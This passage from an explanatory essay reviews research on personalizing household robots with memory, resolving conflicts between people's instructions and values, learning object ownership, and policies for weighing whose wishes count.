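
| Model | Tasks completed with full instructions | When the request relied on one memory | When it relied on two |
|---|---|---|---|
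| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

The models always had the right memories, so the search didn't cause these failures. The models often ignored the memories and used common sense instead. In one case, the person kept her toys on a bench at playtime, but the robot put them on a table in the TV room. The models did much worse on routines involving several objects than on single favourites. The two-memory results come from only 36 tasks, and these are old models, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

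The models performed worse when given more memories, even though the right one was always among them. When Kwon and colleagues let the search work unaided, it missed the needed memory 13.9 per cent of the time if it returned three memories and 3.5 per cent if it returned five. A real robot therefore faces a trade-off, since returning more memories makes the right one more likely to be included but harder for the model to use.

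Summarizing the memories hardly helped large models and hurt small ones, which had been using the full records as examples of how to do a task. A separate user profile worked better. It listed the person's objects and routines and linked them, so that one mug could belong to both a coffee set and a morning routine. The profile improved every model's results, both on requests that relied on one memory and on those that relied on two. The main results don't include a separate score for changed preferences.

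*Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2026) tested how robots handle changed preferences. In some tasks, the person's habits with an object changed, and in others, a phrase came to mean a different object. Other tasks required the robot to combine two or three past conversations.

The POLAR system breaks each conversation into short, dated facts about objects, such as that the person takes a certain backpack on weekend trips. It also keeps brief notes on earlier searches, including which rooms weren't worth checking. POLAR was better at finding the relevant information than a search through the original conversations, where useful facts are mixed with irrelevant ones.

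The table shows how often a simulated robot reached the right object, with no memory, with 15 unprocessed past interactions that included the relevant ones, and with POLAR.

| Model | Combining memories: none | Unprocessed | POLAR | Changed preferences: none | Unprocessed | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.3% | 18.4% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 7.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.7% | 22.7% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 28.1% |
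| GPT-4o-mini | 7.5% | 17.4% | 20.0% | 7.1% | 11.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.6% | 18.1% | 21.8% | 5.0% | 17.8% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-8B | 29.7% | 30.6% | 31.5% | 25.7% | 25.6% | 27.1% |

POLAR added between 0.9 and 3.9 percentage points over unprocessed interactions when the robot had to combine memories. With changed preferences, it added at most 5.8 points and did very slightly worse with GPT-4o-mini. These results don't really support Lee and colleagues' claim that POLAR's advantage is especially clear in these two kinds of task.

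No model succeeded more than 28.1 per cent of the time after a preference had changed. Some of those failures must be due to navigation, since the robot had to find its way to within two metres of the object. Qwen2.5-VL did almost as well with no memory as with POLAR, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it used what it remembered.

Recording the date of each memory helps when a new instruction replaces an old one, because the newer one is usually right, but it could cause trouble when the new instruction is a temporary exception. At next week's lecture, the robot's newest memory of where to distribute handouts will be "Hand them out at the door." If the robot prefers recent memories and didn't store that request as an exception for one day, it will go back to the door.

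The robot may also fail to retrieve the exit rule. "Keep exits clear" doesn't mention handouts, so a search for memories similar to "Please do the handouts" could easily miss it. The robot should store hard constraints separately from the memory it searches and check every plan against all of them.

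## What should a robot do when people or their values conflict?

The course organiser can settle a contradiction in his own instructions, but other people in the lecture hall may want something different. Suppose he whispers, "Hand them out now," and the guest lecturer says, "Please wait until I've finished." The robot could know exactly what each of them wants and still not know whose request to follow.

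Other conflicts involve only one instruction. The organiser might ask for a coffee when the only way to reach him is along a row of students, who would have to stand up. These bystanders haven't told the robot anything, so it has little evidence of how much they mind, and their silence doesn't mean they agree. Or he might ask the robot to clear the desks when his own diary is lying open on one of them. Then two of his own values conflict, tidiness and privacy. If the robot knew how much he cared about each, it would know what to do.

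### Eight thousand household dilemmas

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents a test of conflicts between values. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot can mop the floor so that nobody slips, or it can comfort her first.

Each scene started with the age, job, household size and other details of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, which covers 64 countries. The researchers added a room and a time of day, and a language model wrote a situation in which a household robot had to make a choice. The model then proposed 17 actions, each meant to serve a different value drawn from earlier robotics research. Language models also wrote how each person affected would react to each action, and used those reactions to name the value that the action put first. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's point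 of view.

GPT-5.4-mini checked the results with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the scene was realistic and whether the robot could carry out the action. One researcher then spent about 30 hours looking through the remaining images for faults. Of the 16,000 planned scenes, 8,707 remained, with about seven actions each.

To check the automatic filter, two of the researchers judged about 100 examples from each of four stages themselves. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 when the filter passes exactly the examples that the researchers passed. The average scores for the separate criteria ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. But a scene had to meet every criterion to be kept, and the filter disagreed with the researchers fairly often on that overall decision, scoring only 0.68 for the written scenarios and 0.79 for the images.

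About 63 per cent of the images show one person or nobody, so the test is more informative about conflicts between values than about people giving incompatible orders.

### What the models favoured

The researchers tested ten vision-language models used in robotics, including versions of Qwen3-VL, Cosmos-Reason2, Molmo2 and InternVL3. Each model received the image, a description of the robot's task and situation, and the list of actions. It chose the most appropriate action five times, with the actions in a different order each time.

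To turn these choices into priorities, Han and colleagues sorted the actions under ten household norms, such as safety, privacy and efficiency. If a model mopped the floor instead of comforting the woman or giving her some privacy, that counted as one win for safety over consideration and another for safety over privacy. They then gave each norm a number w that best explained the wins and losses, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

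P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

If safety has a w of 3 and privacy a w of 1, safety should be chosen over privacy in 75 per cent of comparisons between them. This is the noisily rational model applied to pairs, with w in place of exp(βR).

Safety and accommodation, which means fitting in with what people are doing, scored high across the models, while privacy and the protection of sensitive information scored low. Han and colleagues consider this worrying because earlier studies found that people care about privacy around household robots. But they don't report what people would choose in the same scenes, and a little lost privacy may often matter less than a wet floor, so the scores don't show that the models' priorities are wrong.

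### Does it help to state a value?

The researchers also told each model which value to put first and counted how often it chose an action that did so. The averages below are calculated from the ten models' results.

| Requested value | Average success | Range | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the model's usual choice | 73.9% | 65.3–79.7% | about 35% |
| Different from its usual choice | 19.3% | 13.4–24.6% | about 20% |

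When the request went against a model's usual choice, the ten models did about as well as if they had picked actions at random, and six of them did worse.

Han and colleagues' explanation, that the models failed to override their default preferences, can't fully account for these results. A model that always repeated its usual choice would have scored 100 per cent in the first row and zero in the second. These models often abandoned their usual choice even when following the prompt required it. Some were probably inconsistent from one run to the next, and some failed to match actions to the values they served. Models did better when they could correctly name the value behind an action, but their success rate with conflicting requests was still between 15.9 and 29.3 per cent.

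When the prompt included a specific value such as "protecting a labeled-allergy-sensitive item" instead of a broad norm, average success with conflicting requests rose from 19 to 25 per cent. Training helped much more, raising the smallest Qwen model's success rate with conflicting requests from 18 to 78 per cent. The model was trained on 70 per cent of the scenes and tested on scenes it hadn't seen, but these came from the same process as the training scenes, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do in a real home.

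Most of the ten models were small, with two to eight billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and the researchers left out the most capable general-purpose models. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested several of those as controllers for a simulated household robot. In 11 episodes, the study reversed a household rule, for example by having the robot serve children before elders instead of after them. Models that had followed the original rule also followed the reversed one in 56 of 57 cases. "Serve the children first" is easier to apply than "prioritize privacy", but the result suggests that large models can follow a household's stated priorities even when they are unusual.

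The same models all scored lowest on the set of episodes about managing requests that affect more than one person. The best, GPT-6 Astra, passed 77 per cent of them. Negotiation was also among the three weakest skills in the general episodes. Kim and colleagues designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, which makes scoring possible but leaves out conflicts in which reasonable people would disagree about which outcome is appropriate.

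### When somebody else is at the sink

*COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for handling conflicts that arise when other people get in the way of a robot's task. The system sorts these conflicts into four types and gives the robot four possible responses to each. One is always to tell the user and wait for instructions. The table lists the other three.

| Type of conflict | Other responses |
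|---|---|
| The target is missing | Ask people nearby, find a similar object or place, or make a new plan |
| Someone is using the space or object | Wait, speak to the person, or find a similar object or place |
| An object is in an unsuitable state, such as a full container | Ask people nearby, find a similar object or place, or make a new plan |
| Another person talks to the robot or gives it an order | Ignore them, pause to talk, or switch to the new person or task |

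Before using the robot, a person looks at five examples of each type of conflict, picks a response to each and marks how urgent it is on a three-level scale. When a new conflict comes up, GPT-4o receives the five examples of that type, summarizes the person's preferences and predicts which response she would want. If she usually chooses to wait for people but chooses to go elsewhere when the task is urgent, GPT-4o's predictions should reflect both preferences.

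The published results cover only how well COMMET detects conflicts. Its best version was right 87.3 per cent of the time, compared with 73.6 per cent for GPT-4o. It correctly identified 77.2 per cent of the conflicts, compared with 50 per cent for GPT-4o, and took 1.8 seconds instead of 5. Li and colleagues don't mention separate data for tuning the system's settings, so these figures may be slightly too high. They also built a screen on which users could rate the predicted responses, but they report no ratings and no accuracy for the predictions. A random guess among four responses would be right a quarter of the time. Without an accuracy figure to compare with that, we don't know whether five examples are enough.

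COMMET also learns only from the user. In the paper's main example, a user has told the robot to put an apple in the sink while somebody else is washing their hands there. Li and colleagues write that if the user is in a hurry, the best choice is to tell the person to leave. The person at the sink has no say, and the system has nowhere to record their preferences.

### A vacuum cleaner in one living room

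A robot can also try to judge from what it sees whether a task would bother the people around it. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*, Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026) connected GPT-4o to a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot acting as a vacuum cleaner. The robot turned on the spot and took ten pictures. GPT-4o listed the people, pets and activities in them, reasoned about the values involved and the time of day, and decided whether to clean, keep watching or return to the charger.

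| What was happening | Decision | GPT-4o's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone was watching television | Wait | The noise would disturb them |
| Someone was using a phone | Clean | Using a phone doesn't require silence |
| A dog was moving about nearby | Don't clean | The dog could get hurt or be frightened by the noise |

These decisions seem sensible, though someone reading a long message may want silence too. GPT-4o made the decisions from pictures taken near the floor with part of the view blocked. But the researchers only observed what the robot did, and reported no success rate or ratings from the people in the room.

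Even if all three decisions were right, they would be weak evidence of the robot's reliability. A robot that was right 37 per cent of the time would get three independent decisions right about once in 20 tries, and these three may not be independent because they came from the same room. The trial shows that the system can make plausible decisions in a real home, but not how often it would do so or whether it could handle two people in the room who disagreed about the noise.

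The robot also created a conflict between cleanliness and privacy, because it used pictures from inside the home to decide when to clean. Abbo and colleagues suggest that running the model locally would reduce this problem.

### Learning whose permission matters

The robot can avoid some conflicts by learning whose permission it needs. For objects, this is often the owner's. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, gave a robot called Baxter three kinds of knowledge:

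- general rules, such as not throwing away anything that somebody owns
- permissions and prohibitions for particular objects
- the probability that each person owns each object

If the robot is 75 per cent sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, it is also 75 per cent sure that it mustn't throw the wallet away. It leaves the wallet alone if that figure is above a threshold the user has chosen.

If a robot reaches for a mug and somebody says, "Don't, that's Casey's!", it can learn from that one objection who owns the mug, that it shouldn't pick this mug up, and that ownership is the reason. If the person says only "Don't throw that away," the robot can use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely it is that somebody owns the object. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the mug was Casey's. Throwing it away would certainly be forbidden if it was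 Casey's, and would have a 20 per cent chance of being forbidden for some other reason if it wasn't. After the objection, the probability that the mug is Casey's rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68 per cent. The robot's starting guess comes from the object's position and colour, and from how recently each person handled it.

In simulation, the robot had to clear away 20 blocks, and three people each owned five of them. It started without knowing the rules or the owners, and received a correction after every mistake. When told to throw away every block unless a rule forbade it, the robot made 6.3 mistakes on average. A robot that assumed it could throw everything away would have made 15.

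Tan and colleagues also showed the real robot refusing an order. One user, Xuan, had claimed some objects, and when a second user, Jake, told the robot to throw one away, it apologized and refused. Jake then claimed that the object was his alone, and the robot threw it away. A robot that believes the latest claim can't protect an owner from someone who is lying or mistaken.

Newer systems try to work out who owns things by watching people. *COOL* (2026) infers ownership from how people use objects, but its inferences can be uncertain when somebody borrows an object or handles it only briefly. The tests took place in a single office. Learning to respect people's property this way also intrudes a little on their privacy, because the system has to keep long-term records of who touched what and where.

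Ownership doesn't always decide the matter, either. In *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution*, Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz showed 54 people pictures of two men, Adam and Bob, with mugs in a café. Of these people, 98.1 per cent expected Bob to pick up his own mug, but when Adam was about to knock his coffee off the table, 88.8 per cent expected Bob to grab Adam's. And 96.2 per cent expected a waiter to take the empty mug, whoever it belonged to, because refilling it is a waiter's job. The participants were predicting what people would do, so the study doesn't show that they would let a robot do the same.

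The robot can find out who owns a diary left on a desk, but some things, such as the quiet during a lecture, have no owner.

### Whose wishes should count?

The simplest policy is to obey the robot's owner, or whoever gave it the task. People can then predict what the robot will do, and someone is responsible for it. Obedience also looks safer than leaving the decision to a model that can't reliably put privacy first even when told to. COMMET works roughly this way, and the vacuum robot was instructed to respect "the homeowner's values". But under this policy everyone else matters only as much as the owner cares about them, which is why the person at the sink is told to leave. In a shared building, it may not even be clear who the owner is. The university bought the robot, the organiser gives it its tasks, and the lecturer is trying to speak.

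A ranking by role would settle that case. The lecturer could decide what happens while she is speaking, and the organiser could decide how the handouts reach people. The best reason for using roles is that the people in them often have relevant knowledge and responsibility. A caregiver may know that a patient is likely to fall, and will have to deal with the consequences if the patient does. But a caregiver's authority over fall risks shouldn't extend to what the patient has for breakfast. Somebody has to write down the limits of each role's authority, because without them the person at the bottom of the ranking loses every conflict.

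#### Weighing everyone's interests

Neither policy does much to protect the students who have to stand up so that the organiser can have his coffee. The robot could instead estimate how much each option helps or harms everyone affected and choose the one with the best total. The argument for this is that a small convenience for one person shouldn't outweigh a large burden on others just because he made the request.

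Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a way of weighing people's reasons. In their example, a robot is assessing an older person's frailty, and it has to decide between the conflicting wishes of the caregiver and the person being assessed. Each reason gets a score between 0 and 1 and can support or attack an option. For each option, the robot adds up the supporting scores and subtracts the attacking ones to get E. An option that starts at 0.5 then ends at

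0.5 + 0.5 × E² / (1 + E²)

if E is positive, and at 0.5 minus the same amount if E is negative.

Suppose the caregiver wants to repeat a walking test because the result looks wrong (0.8), but the patient feels unsafe (0.6) and doesn't want to. The robot then detects a risk of falling (0.7). The scores are invented.

| Reasons considered | Repeat the test | Don't repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The caregiver's and the patient's | 0.52 | 0.48 |
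| Both, plus the risk of falling | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The robot changes its decision, and anyone can see which reason changed it. That openness is an advantage over asking a language model to decide. But the decision depends heavily on the starting scores. If the patient's reason had scored 0.9 instead of 0.6, she would have got her way before the robot detected any risk. Civit and colleagues present the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show whether patients and caregivers would find the decisions fair.

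A deeper problem is that the robot can't learn from people's choices how to put their scores on a common scale. Suppose it has watched the organiser and the lecturer make choices, and estimates that handing out the sheets now is worth 2 points to the organiser and −3 to the lecturer. The total is −1, so the robot should wait. But it can't tell strong preferences from careful choices, so the organiser's behaviour would fit scores ten times as large just as well if he chose less carefully. Handing out the sheets would then be worth 20 points to him, the total would be +17, and the robot should interrupt the lecturer.

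*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) notes that direct comparisons between different groups' utilities (numerical measures of how good an outcome is for them) are difficult to justify in advance. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) adopts a convention instead, scaling each person's vector of weights to the same length before averaging them. Someone with weights of 3 for speed and 4 for quiet then counts as much as someone with 0.3 and 0.4, since both become 0.6 and 0.8. This stops anyone from gaining influence by using bigger numbers, but it ignores the possibility that the first person really does care ten times as much.

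Even if the robot could compare people's interests, it would still have to decide whether to add them up. In the earlier example with 40 students, adding up the points favoured interrupting the lecturer. A rule that protects whoever fares worst would have the robot wait, however many students there were.

#### Handing the decision back

The robot could avoid these calculations by telling the people that they disagree and letting them sort it out. They know things it doesn't, such as who did whom a favour last week, and they can agree on a compromise that wasn't among its options. They may also accept a decision more readily if they made it themselves. The robot in Civit and colleagues' system can ask users for more input when two options tie.

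Apart from the burden of asking, the main difficulty is deciding whom to ask. COMMET's robot consults its user, not the person it would disturb. A student may not feel free to object in front of the organiser, and some people affected may not be in the room. Waiting for an answer also favours one side, because while the robot waits beside the door, the lecturer gets the quiet she wanted and the organiser doesn't get his handouts distributed.

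Handing the decision back still seems best when a conflict is serious and there is time, provided the robot asks those who would be worse off. For smaller conflicts, it should first look for an option that hardly bothers anyone, such as using another sink or taking a longer way round the students. If there isn't one, it can go by whose permission the action needs. So it should leave the diary where it is until the organiser says otherwise, and keep the handouts until the lecturer has finished. It should compare how strongly people feel only as a last resort, because that is what it is least able to do.
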